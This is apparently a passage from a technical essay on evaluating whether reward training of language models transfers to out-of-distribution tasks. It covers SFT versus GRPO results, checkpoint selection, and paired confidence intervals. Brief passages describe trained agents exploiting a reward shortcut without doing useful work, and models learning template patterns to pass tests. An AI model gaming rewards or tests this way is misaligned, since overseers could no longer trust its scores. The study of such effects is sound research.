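Jin and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiments with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and testing checkpoints throughout SFT. On the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule kept rising until checkpoint 140, as its arithmetic improved, and then declined until the run ended at checkpoint 1,100. They call this decline *OOD forgetting*.

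Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen tasks under the training rule kept rising and the loss on them kept falling. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and a team watching an ordinary validation set would see nothing wrong.

Jin and colleagues also scored Llama on five general benchmarks at the best SFT checkpoint, at the last one, and after reward training:

| Benchmark | Best SFT | Last SFT | After reward training |
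|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81 | 62 | 69 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44 | 32 | 44 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 46 | 36 | 37 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Average | 55.6 | 45.4 | 51.4 |

Reward training raised the last SFT checkpoint's average score by 6 points but left it 4.2 points below that of the best SFT checkpoint. It recovered all the lost points on two benchmarks but only one of the ten lost on MMLU-Pro. The scores are all whole numbers, so the samples may have been as small as 100 questions, and I wouldn't read much into any single difference of a few points.

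Qwen's average fell less, from 70.2 to 67.2, and recovered less, to 68.6. Its IFEval score rose at every stage, from 63 to 67 to 70, so scores can sometimes exceed the earlier peak.

The Qwen run on general reasoning data, described earlier, ended 0.6 points below what Jin and colleagues label the best OOD checkpoint. Other tables in their paper list the same scores for the model before any SFT, so the comparison is with the base model. The whole sequence of training therefore slightly lowered OOD performance, while average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.5 to 43.2.

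That small OOD loss is an average of large gains and losses. The final model beat the base model by 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.5 on SuperGPQA, another test of academic knowledge, so on those two benchmarks reward training did more than recover lost performance. On IFEval, the final model scored 9.1 points below the base model, and reward training had recovered almost none of that loss.

### Reward training repairs only some checkpoints

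How much reward training recovers also depends on when SFT stops. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO from 16 different SFT checkpoints of Qwen on the card game:

| SFT checkpoints | ID accuracy before GRPO | Average OOD change from GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 20–32% | −2.6 |
| 400 to 1,100 | 32–57% | +2.9 |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 61–68% | −5.6 |

Each score comes from 234 test problems, which gives a standard error of more than 2 points, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence. But the direction of the change switched only twice across the 16 checkpoints, which is hard to explain by noise. Starting from the last checkpoint, GRPO raised ID accuracy from 67.5% to 73.1% and lowered OOD accuracy from 12.8% to 9.8%. A team that started there would conclude that reward training harms transfer, but it would conclude the opposite if it started at checkpoint 800.

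Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of right and wrong answers, since the algorithm learns little when nearly all attempts get the same reward. For Llama, they estimate that reward training works when ID accuracy is between about 40% and 80%. This could explain why reward training failed from the early Qwen checkpoints, but it doesn't explain the late failures, which began at 61–68%, well inside that range. Their other suggestion, that long SFT leaves a model's answers too uniform for it to explore, fits the late failures better.

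GRPO did better than PPO on in-distribution tasks and worse on out-of-distribution tasks, though neither generally outscored the best SFT checkpoint.

Without any SFT, 400 steps of GRPO raised the 7B Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 7.7% to 12.3%, but lowered its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2 and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5. GPQA questions have four options, so 15% is worse than guessing. Many answers were probably in a format that the grader couldn't parse, which would explain part of the GPQA drop.

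To look for a cause inside the models, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values). Replacing the last SFT checkpoint's strengths with those from the best one made almost no difference. Replacing the directions changed performance much more, and in Llama, doing so for certain layers restored some OOD accuracy. Qwen was less sensitive, and Jin and colleagues don't present these results as a complete causal explanation.

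### Results that favour transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared both kinds of training directly with a base model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics questions only. One version learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning. Another learned by GRPO, with a reward for the right final answer. These are the average scores on three groups of four benchmarks:

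| Benchmarks | Base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The GRPO model had no SFT stage to recover from, so its improvements are gains over the base model. Some of them may still come from learning to give usable answers. GRPO raised the score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, from 10 to 28.2, and the base model's low score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

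Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a *Transferability Index*. For each group of benchmarks g, they first average the relative gains:

$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},\qquad \text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here B_g is the set of benchmarks in the group and R_b is the score on benchmark b. An index of 50 means the group's average relative gain was half that in mathematics, and a negative index normally means the model got worse there. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29.3 for GRPO and −41.2 for SFT. This contrast is reliable because GRPO raised scores on all four benchmarks and SFT lowered them all. Across more than 20 publicly available models, those trained by reinforcement learning also had consistently higher indices than those trained by SFT.

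The size of the index is less reliable than its sign. Dividing by the base score gives enormous weight to any benchmark where the base model did badly. On ACPBench, a planning test, GRPO raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, whereas its 15-point gain on GPQA counts as only 35%. Without ACPBench, the GRPO model's index for other reasoning would fall from about 84 to 15. (The paper gives 79.6, but its own scores and formula produce 84. For the SFT model it gives 68.6, and the same calculation produces 86, so the two models are nearly tied.)

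A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index. A second SFT model, trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, even though it did worse than the base model on two of the four benchmarks.

Huan and colleagues argue that the advantage of reward training comes from *on-policy* data, which are responses the model itself produces during training. The model is already fairly likely to produce these responses, so learning from them should change it less than imitating another model's text. In support, they found that GRPO changed the model's word probabilities much less than SFT did. It also moved the model's internal representations less, by 8.5 units on mathematics compared with 19.2 for SFT.

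On non-reasoning tasks, however, the representations moved almost equally far, 36.9 units for GRPO and 38.2 for SFT, even though the scores differed most on these tasks. The two methods also differ in more than the source of their responses, since GRPO learns from wrong answers and SFT doesn't. On-policy data is a plausible cause and worth trying as a remedy, but these results don't isolate its effect.

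In the biology experiments by Fesser and colleagues, unlike in those of Jin and colleagues, reward training passed the best OOD score reached at any point in SFT. One task was the DNA problem described earlier. The other used RNA data and required the model to pick the most promising drug target from five genes. Its OOD test used a disease absent from training.

| Task and model | ID, SFT start | ID, after reward training | OOD, best SFT | OOD, after reward training |
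|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7B | 0.893 | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.815 |
| DNA, 4B | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.755 | 0.838 |
| RNA, 1.7B | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.568 | 0.689 |
| RNA, 4B | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.627 | 0.745 |

Reward training improved both ID and OOD scores in three of the four cases. The small RNA model gained OOD but lost 9 points ID, the opposite of the usual worry that only ID scores will improve. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's main text reports a DNA improvement of about 0.05 during reward training, while its appendix reports about 0.10. The comparison is still demanding, because the SFT baseline is the checkpoint with the best OOD score.

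### Results against it

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much weaker transfer. They compared each of 18 publicly available reward-trained models with the model it started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, reward training raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points in the others.

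Results varied widely around those averages. Six of the 18 models improved OOD, and eight got worse in their own training domain. Without the two largest ID gains, the average ID change would be slightly negative. The two models with those gains started from coding models that could barely answer some of the tests. One went from 0.5% to 76.8% on a set of easy programming exercises, which looks more like learning to produce a valid answer than learning to program.

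To remove differences between developers' methods, Hu and colleagues also trained three models. They started each from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it with GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points on ID tasks and lost 1.8 on OOD tasks. None of the three showed a statistically significant gain across its OOD tasks as a whole.

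Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either one lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in *reasoning patterns* between the domains. They had a language model solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks, labelled each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on, and compared how often each kind of step occurred. Mathematics and code were the most alike, with a divergence of 0.18. The divergence was 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

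This fits the transfer between mathematics and code, but the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions improved mathematics while training on mathematics made knowledge scores worse. The knowledge-trained model even lost accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks, although its training reward had risen by 71%. Its training questions apparently have little in common with those benchmarks beyond the label "knowledge".

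Sarangi and Salam (2025) found a similar result for social reasoning in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to work out what characters in a story know or believe. They trained a separate copy on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets and held out a fourth, OpenToM. Scores on the training datasets rose sharply, in one case from 27% to over 90%. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

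The untrained model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step and 55.3% with a plain prompt. All seven trained models beat the plain-prompt score, but the step-by-step score is the fairer baseline because reward training had taught those models to reason before answering. With about 600 test questions, their differences from 59.2% are within sampling error.

The model's accuracy on FANToM conversations fell from 27% to 14.5% after training only on ExploreToM stories. The model trained on FANToM reached 91.5% on yes-or-no questions about who believes what, but when asked to list the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%.

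Sarangi and Salam also found a case where apparent transfer probably came from a shortcut. They trained the model on questions with up to three nested beliefs (A thinks that B thinks that C thinks) and tested it on four. Accuracy on the four-level questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%, but accuracy on one-level questions reached only 73.3%. If the model were really reasoning about beliefs, it should be less accurate on longer chains. The stories came from templates, and the model had probably learned a pattern that works best on long chains.

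### What the model knew before reward training

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that reward training can't improve a task unless the base model already has some ability at it. Their proof considers the ideal result of training with a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability Q, the ideal trained model does so with probability

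$$\frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ},\qquad a=e^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, a is about 7.4. A success rate of 0.1% then rises only to 0.7%, while 27% rises to 73%, 95% rises to 99%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. The formula covers prompts in the training distribution, so it gives a limit on learning but doesn't by itself predict transfer. It holds only for runs that keep the penalty.

Ni and colleagues then trained small models from scratch, which let them control everything the models had seen. In one experiment, the model had to apply a fixed character mapping to a string one, two or three times. When pretraining contained no three-step tasks, accuracy on them was zero both before and after GRPO. When three-step tasks made up between 2.5% and a third of pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on them by 8 to 39 points.

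Many of the gains reported as OOD came from running GRPO on the OOD tasks themselves, which isn't transfer as defined here. When GRPO used only ID tasks, the effects were narrower. Training on two-step tasks helped with three-step tasks, but training on one-step tasks didn't. Gains didn't transfer to tests that used the same mapping with a different set of characters, and performance on them sometimes got worse.

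### How much of the conflict is real

How much reward training improves OOD results depends a good deal on the starting checkpoint. Too much SFT makes a model lose abilities that reward training can restore, as in the card game. A raw base model, like the one Huan and colleagues used, may gain on many benchmarks just by learning to answer clearly. The model that Hu and colleagues trained could already reason and format its answers, so it had less to gain in either way. When Fesser and colleagues divided eight passes through the data between SFT and reward training, one to three passes of SFT followed by reward training gave the best OOD results. On DNA, this raised OOD accuracy to about 0.78, compared with about 0.71 for SFT alone in the same small model.

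The researchers also mean different things by OOD. In the biology tests, the disease or molecular network is new but the question and the rules stay the same, so a skill learned in training still applies. In the card game, a habit learned in training gives the wrong answer. Moving from mathematics to law changes both the knowledge and the style of reasoning. As with transfer between agent environments, one overall conclusion about "OOD performance" would mix these cases.

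Model size explains less. In Jin and colleagues' reasoning run, reward training recovered 85% of the lost OOD average in the 7B model and 36% in a 3B model, which suggests that size helps. But Hu and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In their sample, the OOD change was +4.0 points for the 1.5B version of the coding model DeepCoder and −5.7 for the 14B version. The 14B model that transferred well for Huan and colleagues also differs from the small models in its starting point and training data, so we can't attribute its transfer to size.

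Several results still don't fit together:

- Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on a 3B Llama model, and its OOD accuracy rose by 1.4 points instead of falling by 1.8. They describe the two runs as consistent because the difference between ID and OOD gains was about 5 points in both, but one model got better elsewhere and the other got worse.
- Starting GRPO without SFT raised the GPQA score from 42.6 to 57.7 for Huan and colleagues, and more than halved it for Jin and colleagues.
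- Reward training passed the SFT peak in biology but generally not in the card game. The two sets of experiments differ in their tasks, their starting checkpoints and how much of the model they trained, and neither varies these one at a time.
- Ni and colleagues found that GRPO couldn't combine two operations unless pretraining had included the combination, whereas Abdulsalam and colleagues concluded that reward training does build new strategies out of simpler skills.

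A team therefore can't infer the effect of its own run from a general rule about SFT and reinforcement learning. It has to keep the earlier models and test them.

### The models to keep

| Model to compare with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Base model, before any of the team's training | Whether the whole sequence of training helped |
| Checkpoint where reward training began | What reward training added |
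| Best earlier SFT checkpoint on OOD tasks | Whether that addition is new or a recovery |
| SFT continued from the same checkpoint, on the same prompts | Whether reward training did better than more SFT would have |

The first three are the minimum for any run that includes SFT. The fourth is needed only if the team wants to claim that reward training is the better method, and it should get a similar amount of compute. If reward training starts directly from the base model, the first two are the same model and there is no SFT checkpoint.

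The team needs to save SFT checkpoints early, since Llama's peak on the card game came about an eighth of the way through the run. The team should pick the best checkpoint using OOD validation tasks and then score it on the locked set. Every model should get the same tasks, sampling settings and grader. The base model should also get a prompt that brings out its best performance, or the team may credit training with a gain that a sentence of instructions could have produced.

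Many teams start from a model that another developer has already fine-tuned. That model is the right base for judging the team's own work, but the earlier fine-tuning may have damaged some abilities that the team's training later restores. If the developer has published the original pretrained model or earlier checkpoints, testing those can reveal some of this damage. Otherwise, the team can report an improvement over the model it started from without claiming that the ability is new.

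## Computing whether the gain transferred

Suppose the database team ran reward training straight from its base model and has chosen a checkpoint. It now runs both models once on 400 held-out shop tasks and 400 held-out hospital tasks. The results look like this:

| | Shop tasks (ID) | Hospital tasks (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 140 | 108 |
| Only the tuned model solves (newly solved) | 120 | 44 |
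| Only the base model solves (newly failed) | 40 | 52 |
| Neither solves | 100 | 196 |
| Base model's score | 45% | 40% |
| Tuned model's score | 65% | 38% |

Most reports would print only the last two rows. The calculation needs the newly solved and newly failed tasks.

### From counts to an interval

Give each task +1 if the tuned model newly solves it, −1 if it newly fails it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the gain. With b newly solved tasks, c newly failed tasks and n tasks in all, the gain g and its standard error are

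$$g=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-g^2\right)}$$

and the 95% interval is g ± 1.96 × SE.

On shop tasks, g = (120 − 40)/400 = 20 points. The standard error is √((0.40 − 0.04)/400) = 3.0 points, so the interval runs from about 14 to 26. On hospital tasks, g = (44 − 52)/400 = −2 points, the standard error is about 2.4, and the interval runs from about −6.8 to +2.8.

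The data rule out a hospital gain anywhere near 20 points. They don't establish that hospital performance fell or that it was preserved, because the interval includes both zero and a loss of 6 points.

To claim that hospital performance is unchanged, the team has to state how much change it would ignore. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and tests whether the change lies within them. With a limit of 3 points in either direction, the hospital result fails because the interval extends well below −3. It would pass with a limit of 7, but few people would call a 7-point loss "unchanged".

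This is a *paired* analysis, which compares the two models task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and the comparison cancels that shared part of the noise. If the team had only the two hospital scores, 40% and 38%, it would have to treat them as independent. The standard error would be 3.4 points, and the interval would widen to between −8.8 and +4.8. Pairing reduces the standard error here about as much as doubling the number of tasks would, and it requires only keeping the task-level results.

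The team should also compare the two gains directly, because one gain can be statistically significant and the other not even when the two are nearly equal. Here the difference is 20 − (−2) = 22 points, with a standard error of √(3.0² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.8 and an interval of about 14 to 30. The training clearly helped more on shop tasks than on hospital tasks.

### The transfer ratio

The *transfer ratio* is the OOD gain divided by the ID gain, both measured from the same starting model. For the database team it is −2/20 = −0.10. Fieller's method, which allows for error in both gains, gives an interval of about −0.36 to +0.14, so the hospital gain was at most about a seventh of the shop gain.

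A ratio makes runs easy to compare, but it can mislead in three cases. Like Huan and colleagues' index, it is unreliable when the ID gain is small. Gains of 2 points on shop tasks and 3 on hospital tasks would give an impressive but meaningless 1.5. If a run lost 5 points on shop tasks and 10 on hospital tasks, the ratio would be +2, the same as if it had gained those amounts. And if picking the best checkpoint has inflated the ID gain, the ratio will be too small.

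A run can also get a lower ratio because it gained more on its own tasks. Xi and colleagues' small model gained 72.6 points on the shopping tasks it trained on and 6.3 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.09. Mehta and colleagues' office-work model gained 17.5 points on its own tasks and 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a ratio of 0.33. Someone who cares about the other tasks would have little reason to prefer a gain of 5.8 to one of 6.3, or the reverse. The team should report the ratio next to the two gains it came from, and leave it out if the ID interval comes close to zero.

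### How many tasks a small loss requires

The hospital score fell by 2 points, and the team may want to know whether that loss is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. To detect a true change of size δ with 80% power, which means detecting it four times out of five, and with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, a team needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where v is the variance of the task-by-task differences. For the hospital tasks, v = 0.24 − 0.0004 ≈ 0.24. With δ = 0.02, n comes to about 4,700 tasks. The 400 tasks that the team has would detect a true 2-point loss only about 13% of the time. They can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more.

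The team could have worked this out before running anything. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 40% accuracy that gives 0.24, which matches the hospital tasks. For the shop tasks the rule gives 0.25, but the actual variance was 0.36 because training changed far more answers there than the rule implies.

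Asking each model every question several times also helps. Wang divides the noise in a score into *data noise*, which comes from the choice of test questions, and *prediction noise*, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but that is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

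Suppose it is exactly half for the hospital tasks, so that data noise makes up a fifth of the variance. With four answers per task from each model, the variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.096. The team then needs about 1,900 tasks instead of 4,700, but about 7,500 attempts per model instead of 4,700. Repeated answers therefore make sense when tasks are scarce, but new tasks are better when the team needs to limit attempts.

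The four answers to a task must be averaged before the calculation, because counting them as four separate tasks would make the standard error too small. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. Temperature controls how random the answers are, so lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and it can make the noise worse. In one worked example, it triples the part of the variance that averaging can't remove.

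Wang shows how much these choices can matter by comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One run was ahead throughout. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference, while a paired one put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, but that result describes a stretch of training rather than the single checkpoint that a team would release.

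### What the intervals leave out

The hospital interval already accounts for randomness in individual answers, because that randomness affects how many tasks change from right to wrong or back. But we can't tell from the counts how much of the change came from training. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. If the chance of solving a task varied evenly from 0 to 100% across 400 tasks, a model compared with itself would newly solve about 67 tasks and newly fail another 67. The 44 and 52 in the hospital column are both smaller than that. Reading those 52 tasks one by one to look for abilities that training destroyed is premature, at least until the base model has been run twice to measure how many tasks change without training.

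A more serious omission is that tasks may be related. If the 400 hospital tasks are 20 questions about each of 20 databases, an oddity in one database can affect 20 results. For equally sized groups of *m* tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between differences within a group. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the hospital standard error from 2.4 to 4.2 points and widen the interval to about −10 to +6. Miller found that accounting for such groups made standard errors on real tests up to three times as large. Clustered standard errors correct for this, as does resampling whole databases instead of single tasks.

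The intervals also describe only one trained model. To claim that its *training method* doesn't help with hospital queries, the team has to account for variation between runs, since a different random seed would produce a different model. Suppose the hospital change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a single run, the standard error of a claim about the method is then √(3² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.9 points, and it would still be about 3.1 with 4,700 tasks. The extra tasks could establish that this checkpoint got worse, but not that the method tends to make models worse.

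The only way to account for variation between training runs is to train several times, changing only the seed and using the same rule to choose each checkpoint. Suppose five runs change the hospital score by −2, +3, −5, +1 and −4 points. The average change is −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5.6 to +2.8 (using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because there are only five runs). Reporting only the best run would show a 3-point gain.

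Even this interval is incomplete, because all five runs used the same 400 tasks. As Wang points out, varying the seed on a fixed set of questions doesn't measure the data noise. To include both sources of noise, the team can resample the runs and tasks together a few thousand times, recompute the average gain each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. With only five runs, the interval will probably still be too narrow.

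### One held-out environment is a sample of one

The same problem occurs one level up, among kinds of data. Hospital records are one of many kinds outside the shops, and 4,700 hospital tasks would not show whether the gain transferred to insurance claims or flight bookings.

Xi and colleagues' 7B model, trained on the BabyAI grid world, shows how uncertain such a generalisation can be. Its scores in the four other environments changed by −18.3, −1.8, +5.6 and +1.6 points. If we treat these as a random sample of environments, which is a generous assumption, the average change of −3.2 has an interval of about −20 to +13. Adding tasks within the four environments would hardly narrow it. With only one held-out environment, we couldn't calculate an interval because we couldn't measure how much the change varies between environments.

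In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a reward that would help agents learn small grid-world tasks. Each candidate added reward for four generic events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or box. Two searches with equal budgets, one using the optimiser CMA-ES and the other guessing at random, each produced a winning reward based on the same two tasks. Metoyer then trained fresh agents on a third task to test whether the rewards helped there too. The study tests the transfer of a reward rather than a trained policy, but the statistical problem is the same.

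Metoyer *preregistered* the study, which means publishing the planned tests and the rules for judging them before seeing the results. Metoyer fixed the seeds and comparisons in a public, timestamped record before the search began. The measure was the average success rate over training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison counted as a hit only if it passed a statistical test corrected for the number of comparisons, and as a meaningful improvement only if the average gap was also at least 0.05.

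With 20 seeds for each method, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.457 on the held-out task, the random-search reward 0.298, a standard novelty bonus 0.064, and the task's own reward alone 0.004. The CMA-ES reward's lead over each of the other three was meaningful. The number of seeds mattered because, on one of the training tasks, agents with only the task's own reward succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, so someone who trained a single agent could easily have concluded either that this reward was enough or that it wasn't.

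Two of the registered predictions failed. The CMA-ES reward was predicted to beat the random-search reward on both training tasks, but on one it scored slightly lower. On the other it was ahead by 0.055, which passed the size rule but not the statistical test. Metoyer reports this as a miss, though it could easily have been called a win if the rule hadn't been fixed beforehand. Metoyer adds that a miss doesn't show that the two rewards are equally good.

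Metoyer used 20 seeds and preregistration, but writes that "the transfer claim rests on this single held-out task". A rule fixed in advance kept only those of the four candidate tasks on which the better of two baseline methods scored between 0.05 and 0.85. The chosen task barely qualified, at 0.053, and another narrowly missed, at 0.045. The result was also very different under another kind of change. When Metoyer added an action that let agents collect the extra reward without doing anything useful, the CMA-ES reward's score on one of its own training tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

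In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warn that tuning on a few environments produces *method overfitting*, where results may not carry over even to similar environments. They recommend writing a generator that produces many environments with deliberate variations. The database team could generate 30 database layouts with different naming conventions and table structures, and treat each as one observation. The results would support a claim about the kind of layouts the generator produces, but not about hospitals in general.

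### Points on an easy test and points on a hard one

So far the calculation has treated a point on one test as equal to a point on another. That is reasonable for the database team, because its base model had similar scores on the two tests, 45% and 40%. It would be a mistake if the hospital score had started at 90%, because a 20-point gain would then be impossible.

One way to compare gains across tests is to convert scores to the *probit* scale, which replaces each score with the corresponding position on a bell curve. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where points are harder to gain. On this scale, going from 45% to 65% is the same improvement as going from 90% to about 96%, or from 5% to about 13%. A model that gained 6 points on an easy OOD test might therefore have transferred everything it learned. The conversion assumes a particular relationship between skill and scores,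 which may not hold for every test.

A better approach is to look at how other models do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet and on a range of altered or newly collected images. They plotted each model's score on the standard test against its score on a changed test, with both axes stretched in a similar way, and fitted a line to the 78 models that had no special training for robustness. *Effective robustness* is how far a model lies above that line:

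$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here β(x) is the OOD score that the line predicts for a model with an ID score of x.

Suppose the database team tests a few dozen models that it didn't train and fits a line to their scores. Models that score about 45% on shop tasks score about 40% on hospital tasks, and those that score about 65% on shop tasks score about 50% on hospital tasks. The base model is on this line, at 45% and 40%. The tuned model scores 65% and 38%. Its effective robustness is its hospital score minus the score the line predicts, or 38 − 50 = −12 points. Tuning raised the shop score by 20 points and lowered the hospital score by 2, so the gains differ by 22 points. Other models that are 20 points better on shop tasks are only 10 points better on hospital tasks, so 10 of the 22 points are normal for these two tests and the other 12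 are specific to this training.

Effective robustness can be misleading by itself, because a model can rise above the line by getting worse on the ID test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in the OOD score caused by the intervention. On one test made from video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points among those with a direct comparison. Training on more varied data was the only intervention in the study that helped on several natural distribution shifts, and it didn't always work.

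The method works only if the line predicts OOD scores well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found that it often does. On several pairs of image tests, ID scores explained over 99% of the variation in OOD scores. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line. If reward fine-tuning worked like this, the team could predict the hospital score from the shop score and skip the hospital tasks.

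But the same study found exceptions, the clearest being a test that asks models to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% OOD. Later work found worse ones:

- Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher ID scores had lower OOD scores. Choosing a model by its ID score would then miss the best OOD models.
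- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the points can form a crescent instead of a line when the training data contain a *spurious correlation*, a clue that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that spurious clues combined with wrong labels can make the line slope downwards. Stopping the training before the model had fitted the wrong labels kept the slope positive.

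These studies all used classifiers trained on labelled examples. Still, a shop database with predictable column names and a checker that sometimes accepts wrong queries seem likely to cause similar problems. The team should plot the other models before relying on the line. If the points don't fall along a line, it should report the plain OOD change instead.

### An average can hide inconsistency

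A model could keep the same average score on hospital tasks and still become more or less dependable. For example, if each hospital question has four wordings, one model might answer half the questions correctly in every wording and fail the rest every time, while another has a 50% chance of answering each wording correctly. Both average 50%, but the second gets all four wordings right for only about 6% of questions.

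*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The same five models scored 100% on a lenient version that gives credit for succeeding within four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so every time.

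Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to a person, so those percentages don't describe easy questions in general. With only 136 families, a single model's score of about 86% on the strict measure has a standard error of 3 points, even though the exam has 544 prompts.

In a transfer test, it is useful to apply both measures before and after training. Reward training like that in *DeepSeekMath* might make a model more consistent on hospital tasks without letting it solve any new ones. The team would miss that improvement if it measured only whether the model could ever solve each task. If shop scores rose for the original wording but not for the other three wordings, the model would probably have learned the template.

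### A rule fixed in advance

The database team could interpret its −2 points in several ways after the fact. Someone who likes the model will say there was no significant loss, and someone who doesn't will say the score went down. The rule that the team wrote down before opening the locked tasks should settle that argument. Suppose the team had decided that a hospital gain under 5 points isn't worth having:

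| Hospital result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Interval entirely below 0 | Loss |
| Interval entirely above 0, and gain of at least 5 points | Useful transfer |
| Upper end below 5 points, but not a loss | No useful gain |
| Anything else | Undecided |

The interval from −6.8 to +2.8 supports the conclusion "no useful gain", so the team shouldn't advertise a better query writer. Replacing the model that hospital customers already use should require meeting a separate limit, such as ruling out a loss of more than 3 points. This result doesn't meet that limit, because the interval includes losses of up to 6.8 points.

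The written plan should also name the checkpoint rule, the comparison model, the held-out sets, the number of seeds and answers, and how related tasks will be grouped. If there are several held-out sets, the plan should either name the one that decides the verdict or correct for testing them all. With six independent sets and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 26%. The Holm method, which Metoyer used, multiplies the smallest of six p-values by 6, the next by 5, and so on, before comparing them with 0.05. The report can still include anything the team notices later, labeled as unplanned.

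A team that compares two training *methods* needs a broader plan, because it is making a broader claim. Vinitsky argues in the essay *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (August 2026) that every paper proposing a reinforcement learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, even if it doesn't state one. Readers care about a better score on an old video game or on GSM8K only as evidence that the method will work on their own problem, which the paper never tested. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the same unstated claim, and adds that performance often depends more on an algorithm's settings than on its mathematics.

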